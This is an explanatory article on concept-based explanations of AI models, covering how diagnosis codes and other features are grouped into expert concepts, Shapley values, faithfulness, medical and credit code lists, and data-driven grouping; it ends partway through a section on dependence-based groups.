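# Grouping low-level features into expert concepts in AI explanations

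## What it means to explain a model by concepts

A concept-based explanation explains an AI model's output using categories that people in a field already use. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care may use hundreds of diagnosis codes. Doctors think in terms of respiratory failure, sepsis or kidney disease, and an explanation can use those terms instead of the codes. The same idea appears in lending, insurance, medical image analysis and research on the internals of language models. It is part of explainable AI, a field that tries to make models understandable to the people who build, use or are affected by them.

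Hospital records illustrate why grouping features is useful. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the standard list of diagnoses, and its American version has around 70,000 entries. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care records containing 811 of these codes and examined which ones most changed the predicted risk of death. Respiratory failure (J96.00), cardiac arrest (I46.9) and acute kidney failure (N17.9) stood out, which makes clinical sense. But each diagnosis was its own rare yes-or-no variable, and the researchers judged the result "highly fragmented". When they merged the codes into 553 disease groups before training, the most influential features were broader categories such as respiratory failure, sepsis and renal failure.

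The contrast is sharper for a single patient. One chart might have forty bars, each labelled with a code and most of them tiny, while another chart for the same patient has four: respiratory failure, sepsis, kidney disease and heart disease. People can read the shorter chart at a glance, without a code book. Grouping features also helps when they are correlated. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) point out in *groupShapley* that when features depend strongly on one another, their joint contribution spreads across all of them and leaves many small scores. For example, kidney disease might enter a model through a diagnosis, a dialysis code and two laboratory values, and matter a great deal, though none of the four bars looks important. A single bar for kidney disease shows their combined contribution.

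Jullum and colleagues sorted 23 features in car insurance data into "Personal Information", "Track Record" and "Car Information". For one driver, a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in the past five years, personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim, track record raised it, and car information raised it a little. This explanation is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether the three claims or something else in the track record raised the prediction, since that group also covers licence points, revoked licences and time as a customer. The researchers concede that grouping can hide individual contributions of interest, but think the risk is worth taking when there are many features.

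Grouping features into concepts can hide a detail that matters. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe working with social workers who screen child abuse reports using a model with over 400 features. One expert objected that two parents' missing dates of birth significantly lowered the predicted risk, which made no sense as a protective factor. If the explanation had grouped that feature into a concept called "family background", the expert would not have seen the problem. Zytek and colleagues still favour converting features into a form that suits their readers, which they call an interpretable feature space, because most of the confusion they saw came from the features rather than the type of model.

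### Features, concepts and mappings

A *feature* is one quantity that a model uses. It can be an input variable, such as age or a diagnosis code, or a unit inside a neural network, which is usually called an *internal feature*. A *code* is an entry in a standard list, such as one diagnosis in the ICD. A *concept* is a category that people in a field already use and that covers several features. The *mapping* is the rule that assigns features to concepts. An *attribution* is a number that measures how much a feature or concept changed a model's output.

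Researchers also use the word "concept" more loosely. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how far some property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts any reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not people have a word for it. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) stays closer to ordinary speech, defining a concept as a high-level attribute whose meaning a human has set. Grouping needs this last sense, because a category that no doctor or loan officer recognises can make an explanation shorter but hardly clearer.

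### Where a concept gets its value

In the simplest case, a lookup table maps codes to concepts. Someone has decided in advance that the code N17.9 belongs under kidney failure, so a computer only has to check whether a patient's record contains a code listed under that concept. Anyone can trace the result back to the record by hand. The step from code to concept involves no guesswork, though the table can contain mistakes and the hospital can code records carelessly.

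For images and other raw signals, no table can assign each feature to a concept, because no single pixel belongs to "tumour". The concept has to come from a calculation or from a second model that has learned to recognise it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives examples from tissue slides, including necrosis (dead tissue) and mitotic figures (dividing cells). Experts usually label examples by hand, which takes time, and a model learns to predict the labels. The concept's value is then an estimate, so if the model misses necrosis that is plainly there, the explanation will be wrong too.

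The internal parts of a language model, by contrast, have no labels. Researchers first extract features from the network's activity, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and only then look at what each feature responds to, name it, and group related features together. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour or may be illusory, so the label on a group of features is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

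### The Shapley value, worked on a small risk score

Most grouped explanations of hospital and credit models start from attributions to single features, and the most common kind is the *Shapley value*. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a shared cost among people who used a service together. In a model explanation, the output replaces the cost and the features replace the people. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several explanation methods under this idea and named the result SHAP.

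In words: start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when each one arrives. Repeat this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average change. In symbols, for feature i among a set N of n features:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S.

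An invented risk score makes this concrete:

f = 5a − 4b + 2c + 6abc

Here a stands for a heart failure diagnosis, b for a protective heart drug and c for kidney disease. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The last term adds 6 points only when all three are present, as if the drug harmed damaged kidneys. That patient's score is 5 − 4 + 2 + 6 = 9.

The calculation needs the output for every combination of features. With none present the score is 0. Alone, a gives 5, b gives −4 and c gives 2. In pairs, a and b give 1, a and c give 7, b and c give −2. All three give 9. There are six orders in which to add three features:

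| Order of adding | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5 | −4 | 8 |
| a, c, b | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| b, a, c | 5 | −4 | 8 |
| b, c, a | 11 | −4 | 2 |
| c, a, b | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 11 | −4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **7** | **−2** | **4** |

In the top row, adding a raises the score from 0 to 5, adding b lowers it to 1, and adding c raises it to 9. The formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. Feature a raises the score by 5 when added to the empty set (weight 1/3), by 5 when added to {b} or {c} (weight 1/6 each), and by 11 when added to {b, c} (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 7.

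The three values sum to 9, the whole score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline, which is the input with every feature absent (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). The 6 points that depend on all three features split equally, 2 to each, so the drug ends up at −2 rather than −4.

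The −2 is an average over orders, and most of those orders pass through patients unlike this one. Although the −2 is negative, removing the drug from this patient lowers the score from 9 to 7.

Setting an absent feature to 0 is also a choice, and it affects the Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists other baselines, such as the average value of each feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) says that results from a fixed baseline are highly sensitive to which one is chosen. If the baseline is a person who already takes the drug but has neither disease, that person's score is −4. The values then become 8 for heart failure, 0 for the drug and 5 for kidney disease, which sum to 13, the difference between −4 and 9. Both sets of values are correct, for different comparisons. Lundberg and Lee proved that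 only the Shapley value meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that their proof assumes the meaning of "absent" is already settled.

### Grouping before training and grouping afterwards

A developer can group features into concepts before training the model, which then receives only the concepts. The developer can also group them after training, in which case the model keeps all its features and only the explanation uses concepts.

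When features are grouped before training, the model cannot use details that the concepts leave out, so the explanation does not omit any such details that the model used. The model may predict less accurately for the same reason. Suppose a developer of the invented score replaced a and b with a single feature, "heart condition", equal to 1 if either is present. Under the original formula, a patient with heart failure and no drug scores 5, and a patient with only the drug scores −4. The new model would receive the same input for both patients.

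Vatiwutipong and colleagues measured how much grouping diagnosis codes weakens predictions on real data. They report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing). On the intensive-care records, one type of model reached 0.841 with the 811 raw codes and 0.830 with 553 disease groups, a gap about as large as the margin of error. It reached 0.801 with 209 coarser groups and only 0.653 with the 31 groups of the Elixhauser index, a list of accompanying illnesses. The number of groups cannot fully explain the drop, because the same 31 groups reached 0.829 when the researchers replaced yes-or-no membership with a graded score for how closely a patient's diagnoses resemble each group. The graded scores are harder to interpret, though, because a patient can score above zero for a disease group without having any diagnosis in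 it.

Grouping does not always reduce accuracy, either. On a much larger set of emergency visits, with more than 25,000 code features, grouping the codes by disease raised a neural network's AUC for critical outcomes from 0.774 to 0.857. The other type of model's AUC barely changed, from 0.861 to 0.855. Rare codes give a network little to learn from, and pooling them probably helped.

Grouping features afterwards doesn't change the model or its accuracy. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021) did this with hospital data, using "feature packing" to combine similar features into one without rebuilding the model. For the invented score, a mapping that puts a and b under "heart disease" and c under "kidney disease" could add the feature values, giving 7 − 2 = 5 for the heart and 4 for the kidneys. Treating the heart pair as one unit from the start is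 another option, and gives different numbers. The drug no longer appears in the explanation even though the model still uses it, so grouping afterwards can make the explanation less faithful to the model.

### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who could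 recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation.

This matters more for concepts than for codes, because explanations in familiar words are easy to believe. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, complete 3,735 case reviews, some with Shapley explanations and some without. The explanations made reviewers more confident, but none of the eight variants made them more accurate. Those explanations listed single features, so the result does not carry over directly to concepts. Still, more familiar wording seems unlikely to reduce unearned confidence.

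Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that a model's prediction error plus the length of a completely faithful explanation cannot fall much below the complexity of the task, so a completely faithful explanation of a good model must be long if the task is complex. Both results concern explanations that reproduce all of a model's behaviour, whereas a chart with four bars for one patient describes a single output. Rao also shows that explanations covering a limited region of inputs can be much simpler. The theorems therefore don't quantify how much faithfulness a particular grouping of features loses.

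Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. That degree remains difficult to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions vary across tasks and models. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. For a hospital model, somebody then has to decide which conditions should have their own bars.

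## Choosing concepts that experts already use and mapping codes to them

In medicine, the person choosing concepts seldom has to invent them, because researchers, statisticians and insurers have already grouped diagnoses for their own purposes. The harder part is choosing among their lists and deciding what to do with codes that don't fit. In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) counted 97,584 entries in the US diagnosis list for fiscal year 2025. Hospitals can bill with 74,260 of them, and the rest are headings.

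### The lists available in medicine

The coding system's own headings are the most readily available list of concepts. ICD-9-CM, the edition that US hospitals used until October 2015, had 22,401 codes arranged under 1,247 three-digit categories, 160 sections and 19 chapters. *Evaluating phecodes, clinical classification software, and ICD-9-CM codes* (Wei, Bastarache and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons why such headings can make poor concepts. The three-digit category 250 covers both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which have different causes. Sleep apnoea has one code among diseases of the nervous system and another among "symptoms, signs, and ill-defined conditions". The next edition, ICD-10, separates the two types of diabetes but still spreads some diseases across chapters.

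The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) introduced its Clinical Classifications Software (CCS) in 1999, mainly for statistics on the cost, use and results of care. AHRQ's *Clinical Classifications Software Refined (CCSR) for ICD-10-CM Diagnoses* describes the current version, which sorts more than 70,000 codes into over 530 categories and groups those under 22 body systems. A developer who wants only a handful of bars can use the body systems, which mostly follow the ICD chapters. One exception is dementia and related disorders, which AHRQ puts under the nervous system although many of their codes come from the ICD chapter on mental disorders. The same patient could therefore have a "nervous system" bar under CCSR and a "mental health" bar under the ICD chapters. Algorithms can also learn groups from data, as an alternative to organ systems.

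Researchers at Vanderbilt University built phecodes for genetics studies that test one genetic variant against hundreds of diseases at once. The first version, in 2010, had 733 groups. The version that Wei and colleagues studied in 2017 had 1,866, covering 15,558 ICD-9-CM codes. Its hierarchy included some levels that the ICD lacked, such as "inflammatory bowel disease" above Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. *Next-generation phenotyping* (Shuey, Stead and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, phecodeX, with 3,612 groups. Much of the added detail concerns pregnancy, newborns and birth defects, because the older version concentrated on common adult diseases.

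Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, has its own condition categories. The agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), uses them to adjust payments and hospital death rates for how ill the patients were. *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models* (Krumholz, Coppi and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with 201 categories. CMS merges many of these further for its models of hospital deaths. For instance, its heart attack model has a single diabetes variable that covers four categories.

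A list's original purpose affects what it leaves out. Shuey and colleagues removed most injuries and poisonings from phecodeX because a genetic study has no good way to choose a comparison group for people who happened to be exposed to something. This omission is reasonable in genetics, but an emergency department that used phecodeX to explain its model would have no concept for poisoning.

Purpose also affects where a code ends up. Take ICD-9-CM 250.00, type 2 diabetes with no mention of complications. The software package that Tseng, Chiu and Chen (2021), in *dxpr*, wrote for grouping hospital codes places it in the CCS category "Diabetes mellitus without complication". In phecodes it belongs to "Type 2 diabetes". The phecode label omits whether the patient has complications, the CCS label omits the type of diabetes, and the Medicare variable omits both. Other diagnoses shift in similar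 ways:

| Diagnosis | One list | Another list |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, no complications (ICD-9-CM 250.00) | Phecodes: type 2 diabetes | CCS: diabetes without complication |
| Ulcerative colitis | Phecodes: ulcerative colitis, under inflammatory bowel disease | CCS: one category shared with Crohn's disease |
| Pneumonia due to staphylococcus (ICD-10 J15.2) | Older phecodes: bacterial pneumonia only | phecodeX: a pneumonia group and a staphylococcus group |

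### One concept or several

The code for staphylococcal pneumonia belongs in two groups because it records both an illness and the germ that causes it. Older phecodes put each ICD-9 code in only one group, so anyone counting staphylococcus infections missed patients with this pneumonia. In phecodeX, 12.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes belong to more than one group.

AHRQ also dropped its rule that each code belongs to exactly one category, for the same reason, in the refined version of CCS. Keeping the rule would have meant ranking the conditions within a code, and the best ranking depends on the application. In an example from AHRQ's *User Guide* (2020), hypertensive heart disease without heart failure (I11.9) belongs only to a hypertension category, while hypertensive heart disease with heart failure (I11.0) belongs to both hypertension and heart failure. About 89% of the 72,717 codes in that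 version had a single category, and none had more than five.

Overlap is useful for finding every patient with heart failure, but it complicates a chart of contributions. Suppose I11.0 adds 3 points to a patient's risk score, other hypertension codes add 1 and other heart failure codes add 2, for a total of 6. If the hypertension and heart failure bars both include I11.0 in full, they show 4 and 5, which sum to 9. Splitting the 3 points evenly gives 2.5 and 3.5 and restores the total, though nothing in the model justifies an even split. The developer could instead give the shared code its own bar or assign it to one category. AHRQ publishes a default category for each patient's main diagnosis, which helps with the last option, but some codes have no default. One example, from the documentation of hcup.data, a package for applying the AHRQ categories, is B95.2, "Enterococcus as the cause of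 diseases classified elsewhere". This code identifies the germ, while another code identifies the disease, so B95.2 makes little sense as a main diagnosis.

Sometimes even several concepts are not enough, because a code can also record that something is absent. Callahan, Stefanski and colleagues (2022), who mapped hospital vocabularies to biological ones, discuss a code for a peptic ulcer with obstruction but without bleeding or perforation. Most automatic tools would return the single best match, "peptic ulcer". In a risk model, that match would group a patient recorded as not bleeding with a patient who is bleeding. Callahan and colleagues instead combined peptic ulcer and obstruction with explicit "not" terms for bleeding and perforation. Most of their manual mappings from diagnoses to a standard list of physical abnormalities needed more than one term.

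Under AHRQ's rule for infections, the "infection" bar depends partly on whether a doctor identified and recorded the germ. Acute bronchitis due to mycoplasma (J20.0) counts as both bronchitis and a bacterial infection, and bronchitis due to respiratory syncytial virus (J20.5) counts as both bronchitis and a viral infection. Unspecified acute bronchitis (J20.9) counts only as bronchitis, even though an infection usually causes it. Two patients with the same illness could therefore get different explanations because only one of them had a test.

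### Levels, leftovers and past illnesses

A hierarchy such as phecodes lets the developer choose the level of detail, but a chart that mixes levels counts some codes twice. Wu, Gifford and colleagues (2019) met this problem when they extended phecodes to the newer ICD edition in *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes*. Their automatic method matched ordinary high blood pressure (I10) to both "Hypertension" and the narrower "Essential hypertension" beneath it. They kept only the narrower group, since a program can always recover the parent from the child. When a code matched groups in different branches, they kept both. For example, one code for a sickle-cell disorder that affects the spleen belongs to both "Sickle cell anemia" and "Diseases of spleen".

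Every list also has codes that fit none of its named categories, and the easy solution is to group them as "other". The CCS category "Other thyroid disorders" holds both Graves' disease, in which the thyroid is overactive, and hypothyroidism, in which it is underactive. A bar with that label gives a doctor almost nothing to act on. AHRQ now tries to keep such categories few and small, which means having more categories overall. Shuey and colleagues cut the number of vaguely named groups from 213 to 92 by moving unspecific codes up to the parent group, so that an unspecified form of a disease counts as the disease itself.

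Other codes have no group. Wu and colleagues found phecodes for 94.4% of the distinct ICD-10-CM codes in use at Vanderbilt's hospital, but the remaining 5.6% accounted for 10.3% of all recorded uses. In the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers, unmapped codes made up 6.8% of the distinct codes and 16.3% of the uses. Many of these British codes recorded a personal or family history of disease. At Vanderbilt, most of the unmapped codes left after exclusions concerned outside causes such as car accidents. A model trained on all the codes can still use the unmapped ones, so an explanation needs an "everything else" bar for its total to match the prediction.

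How to group codes for past illness depends on the question being asked. ICD-9-CM has one code for breast cancer (174.9) and another, in a different chapter, for a personal history of it (V10.3). Phecodes and CCS put both under breast cancer. This is clearly right for genetics, since someone who had breast cancer ten years ago still carries the genes that raised her risk. Wei and colleagues note that with separate ICD categories, such a patient could end up in the healthy comparison group. But a cured cancer and an active one are very different for a model that predicts death next month, and a bar labelled "breast cancer" could alarm a doctor whose patient recovered long ago. A family history is different again, because the patient may never have had the disease. New codes for past illness are still being added. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026) reports one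 for a past *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics.

### When the lists change

The official US list of diagnosis codes changes every year. According to the consultancy KZA's *FY 2027 ICD-10-CM Update*, the revision that took effect in October 2026 added 190 billable codes and turned five existing ones into headings. If a hospital starts using the new codes but keeps an old mapping, diagnoses recorded with those codes drop out of their concepts without an error message, and the explanation still looks complete.

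A new edition of a coding system is harder to handle than a yearly update. Wu and colleagues often had to go through the older edition to get from an ICD-10-CM code to a phecode. For example, E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications) maps to ICD-9-CM 250.0 and then to phecode 250.2. Some codes needed four or five such steps through other vocabularies. To check the result, the researchers compared the diseases recorded under each edition for 357,728 patients who had codes from both. Between 70% and 75% of those with a chronic disease under the old codes also had it under the new ones. The researchers then read the records of 30 patients whose disease was missing under the new codes. None had a relevant new code in the 18 months examined, so the mapping had not caused those gaps. Some of these patients had hardly visited the hospital, or had seen only a specialist in another field.

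Groups can also change while their names stay the same. When AHRQ built its refined categories, it did not try to match the earlier versions' patient counts, even for categories that kept their titles. Only 1,020 of the 1,866 older phecodes have a counterpart in phecodeX, though most common diseases do. Shuey and colleagues warn that even shared groups may contain different codes. A hospital that compares this year's "heart failure" bar with last year's should first check that both cover the same codes. Recording the mapping version with each explanation makes this check possible.

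### How well the groups match diseases that doctors recognise

Wei and colleagues compared phecodes, CCS and the ICD's own codes and headings. They chose 25 diseases at random from a catalogue of genetic studies and added the 75 most common other diseases in doctors' problem lists for 189,289 patients. Two reviewers searched each system for a single existing entry that meant the same as each disease. Phecodes had an exact match for 83 of the 100 diseases, the ICD for 53 and CCS for 32.

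The ICD entries were usually too narrow, and the CCS categories were usually too broad. For instance, the closest ICD heading for high blood pressure excluded hypertensive heart disease. Comparing codes with problem lists is a fairly good test for explanations, because the lists contain the words doctors use themselves. The weakness is that the reviewers who judged what counted as an exact match belonged to the team that built phecodes.

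The second part of the study relied less on their judgement. Geneticists already know of many links between gene variants and diseases. If a group captures a disease well, people in the group should carry the linked variant more often than people outside it. Misplaced patients make this difference smaller. The researchers tested 440 known links on up to 35,842 patients with genetic data. Phecodes reproduced 153 of them, ICD codes 143 and CCS 139. Under a stricter statistical threshold, the counts were 43, 34 and 34.

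Phecodes did best again, but by a much smaller margin than in the matching test. They also had an advantage apart from the grouping, because they came with lists of related diseases to exclude from each comparison group. Later research made Shuey and colleagues doubt that the lists help much overall, and they left the lists out of phecodeX.

Broad groups sometimes revealed links that narrower ones missed, and ten links appeared only with CCS. For example, one gene variant has known links to both ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, but phecodes and ICD codes yielded only 200 cases, too few to detect either link. The combined CCS category had 448 cases and did show a link, but not which disease was responsible. The link also appeared with phecodes when the researchers moved up to the parent group, inflammatory bowel disease. A model that learns from few patients involves the same trade-off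 between number of cases and specificity, and a hierarchy at least lets the developer choose a different level for each disease.

### What a model loses when it sees only groups

A group of codes can match doctors' vocabulary and still lose details that matter for prediction. Krumholz and colleagues explain that a model that receives only the group learns one effect for all its codes, roughly an average weighted by how common each code is. Suppose 900 patients in a group have a mild condition that adds 0.1 to a risk score, and 100 have a serious one that adds 1.1. The group's average effect is 0.2, which is a little too high for the 900 and far too low for the 100.

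The researchers tested how much this matters with Medicare records from July 2013 to September 2015. They predicted death within 30 days for 361,175 admissions for heart attack, 716,790 for heart failure and 988,225 for pneumonia. They started from CMS's own models, which use a few dozen grouped variables, and changed them step by step. Each figure is a C statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same measure as the AUC, averaged over five rounds of training on 80% of the admissions and testing on the rest:

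| Version of the model | Heart attack | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS's grouped variables | 0.720 | 0.685 | 0.715 |
| Also uses records of which conditions were present on admission | 0.768 | 0.694 | 0.735 |
| Also separates past diagnoses from current ones | 0.783 | 0.710 | 0.755 |
| Replaces CMS's merged groups with all 201 condition categories | 0.810 | 0.756 | 0.783 |
| Replaces the categories with selected individual codes | 0.826 | 0.776 | 0.804 |

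The study's headline result for heart attack is a rise from 0.720 to 0.826, but more than half of that gain came from using the admission records better and separating past from current diagnoses. Removing the groups accounted for the rest, from 0.783 to 0.826. It also raised the result for heart failure from 0.710 to 0.776 and for pneumonia from 0.755 to 0.804. These are still substantial gains for models that rank hospitals.

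Moving from CMS's merged groups to the 201 condition categories brought 57% to 70% of this improvement, depending on the disease, without using individual codes. This is encouraging for explanations, because a few hundred categories still have names that a doctor recognises, and a chart for one patient only has to show the few that apply. Separating past from current diagnoses also improved all three models, which supports keeping "history of" codes apart when the aim is to predict deaths.

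The last step also changed how variables were selected, so it doesn't isolate the effect of grouping. An algorithm picked the individual codes that best predicted death, but the categories weren't selected this way. The individual-code models therefore had fewer variables, about 146 on average for heart attack, compared with 408 in the models with 201 categories. The researchers also ignored codes that appeared in 0.5% of admissions or fewer, so the result provides little evidence about rare diseases.

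These results and the 2026 tests by Vatiwutipong and colleagues suggest that fine groups are fairly safe and very broad ones are risky, but a developer has to measure the loss on their own data.

### Meaning lost before the grouping starts

Hospital data often pass through another mapping before they reach a model, because many hospitals record care in one format and convert it to a shared research format so that institutions can pool their data. Kohler, Boscá and colleagues studied one such conversion in *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (July 2026). openEHR is a standard for detailed clinical records, built from templates for things like a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading. OMOP is a simpler format for research across many hospitals. The team wrote mappings for 198 templates and measured the mismatches.

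OMOP had no standard concept for 25 of the 291 main identifiers (8.59%) or for 20 of 283 individual answer options, so their records received the code 0, which means "no matching concept". These figures understate the loss of detail because they exclude cases where the team used a broader term. For example, doctors grade heart failure with the New York Heart Association scale, and the openEHR template splits its third class into IIIa and IIIb. OMOP has only class III, so the two grades can't be distinguished after mapping. Merging several racial groups into one category loses detail in a similar way.

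The larger problem was structural, because 87.2% of the 2,289 items in the templates had no field of their own in the OMOP table that received the main record. The figure is high mostly because OMOP's tables have far fewer fields. Many of the items can go into separate linked records, although the study didn't count how many, so the figure doesn't measure how much information the conversion loses. In the template for a diagnosis, for example, only four of the 16 items fit directly into OMOP's table of conditions. Severity, body site and certainty need linked records, and the time when a clinician first recognised the problem has no place at all. An analyst who reads only the main table would see the diagnosis without knowing whether the doctor was sure of it.

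In addition, 35 of the 87 OMOP columns in use received values from more than one source item. Most held dates. In the other 14, the same column could mean different things in different records, which is worse for an explanation because one feature name then stands for several facts. Kohler and colleagues didn't test whether any of this changes a model's predictions. They also built the conversion tool and would like OMOP to move closer to openEHR. However, they made their measurement code public and acknowledge that OMOP's simplicity is deliberate and suits large studies. Whoever chooses the concepts should at least check the original records as well as the converted ones, because an explanation can't show distinctions that the conversion removed from the model's data.

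### Credit, and fields without a list

Lending has shorter lists than medicine. FICO, whose credit scores are the most widely used in the US, describes its scores with five categories: payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history, new credit and credit mix. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse an application, and a sample notice in the federal rules has a longer list, including "bankruptcy", "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income".

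The two lists differ much as phecodes and CCS do. The sample notice lists bankruptcy and late payment as separate reasons, but FICO counts both under payment history. The notice also lists length of employment, which has no FICO category because FICO scores don't use it. The share of a credit card limit that someone has used belongs under FICO's "amounts owed". The nearest entry in the notice compares debts with income, so a lender who picked it would give the applicant a misleading reason. It would be better for the lender to write a more accurate reason of its own.

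In many fields, such as factory maintenance, there may be no existing list of concepts, so the developer has to get them from experts. One common method is card sorting. Each expert gets cards labeled with feature names, sorts related cards into piles and names each pile. This works best if the experts sort alone first, because a senior colleague's opinion can otherwise keep others from disagreeing.

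The developer can then measure how far the experts agree. Simple percentages are misleading, since people who sort cards into a few large piles will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. If two loan officers use the same set of categories, agree on 80 of 100 features and would agree on 30 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The two reviewers in Wei and colleagues' matching test reached 0.94, and a third settled their disagreements. But they were comparing diseases with existing entries, and people who have to invent the categories will probably agree less.

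Experts find it easier to edit a draft than to start with a blank page. For phecodeX, Shuey and colleagues sent draft groups to 22 clinicians according to their specialties, then discussed the changes and revised the groups until they settled on a final version. They call the process "inherently subjective". Language models can now write such drafts or suggest codes, but their suggestions need checking. Park and colleagues had a model propose an ICD code for each of 53,746 mentions of a diagnosis in medical exam questions, then looked up every code in the official list. They found that 83.2% existed and were billable. This check catches invented codes but not real codes for the wrong disease, so an expert still has to review the mapping.

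The features most worth showing to experts are those that seem to fit two concepts or none. In the child welfare model that Zytek and colleagues studied, for example, missing dates of birth look like family information but describe how complete the file is. A separate concept for missing records would have kept them visible.

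## Finding groups from data

Experts may disagree on how to sort a factory's 300 sensors, and the categories they do agree on can separate variables that behave almost identically. For example, a creatinine test might belong under "laboratory results" and a dialysis order under "treatments", though both reflect failing kidneys. Groups can instead come from the data, based on either how variables relate to each other or how a model uses them.

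### Grouping variables that depend on each other

When two variables carry the same information, a model can rely on either one, and which it uses is largely an accident of training. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give a simple example. Variables x₁ and x₂ are almost exact copies of each other, x₃ is unrelated to them, and all three average zero. The model is

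f = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃

where α is any number from 0 to 1. Changing α hardly affects the predictions, because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, but it does affect the Shapley values. Take a person for whom all three variables equal 1. The prediction is 3 whatever α is. If α is 0, the variables score 1, 1 and 1. If α is 1, they score 2, 0 and 1. The pair's total is 2 in both cases, so a single bar for the pair would stay the same.

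These scores also depend on how the calculation fills in absent variables. The common *marginal* method takes values from other people's records without accounting for how they relate to the variables that are present, so it can combine values that never occur together, such as a high x₁ with a low x₂. The *conditional* method fills in only values that fit the ones present. Under this method, x₁ and x₂ each score about 1 for every α. These scores are stable, but they give x₂ credit even when α is 1 and the model doesn't use it. Conditional values are also very hard to compute for models with many variables.

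Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that grouping can remove this conflict. If the variables in each group are statistically independent of those in all other groups, both methods give the same group Shapley values. Variables within a group can depend on each other to any degree. Two models with similar predictions must then have similar group scores, because the root-mean-square difference between their scores for a group can't exceed that between their predictions. Real groups are seldom fully independent, but the result holds approximately when the dependence between them is weak.

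Summed Shapley values also require the model to be a sum of separate parts, one for each group, with no interactions between groups. Suppose instead that f = x₂x₃, x₁ is again nearly a copy of x₂, and the product for one person is 6. The marginal method gives x₁ and x₂ a total of 3, while the conditional method gives them about 2. The group Shapley value is 3 under both. The invented heart and kidney score also fails this condition because its last term combines heart features with kidney disease. The Owen value, explained in the next section, does not need the condition.

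To form such groups, a developer has to measure how strongly variables depend on each other. Ordinary correlation detects only roughly linear relationships, so Miroshnikov and colleagues used the maximal information coefficient, which ranges from 0 for independent variables to 1. Their procedure starts with each variable in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members depend on each other most on average, until one group remains. The merges form a tree, which the developer cuts at a chosen level of dependence. In a test with seven variables in three known groups, this method recovered all three groups. The same procedure with correlation grouped only two of the seven variables, because it missed relationships shaped like a parabola, a wave and a circle.

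The researchers then checked the stability result on artificial data from the formula y = 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. The variable x₁ plays no part in this formula but closely tracks x₂. They trained five models on five versions of the data, in which x₁ and x₂ tracked each other perfectly at first and a little less closely each time. The table shows how far each model was from the true formula, as a root-mean-square difference:

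| Model | Predictions | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Score for x₁ and x₂ as a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

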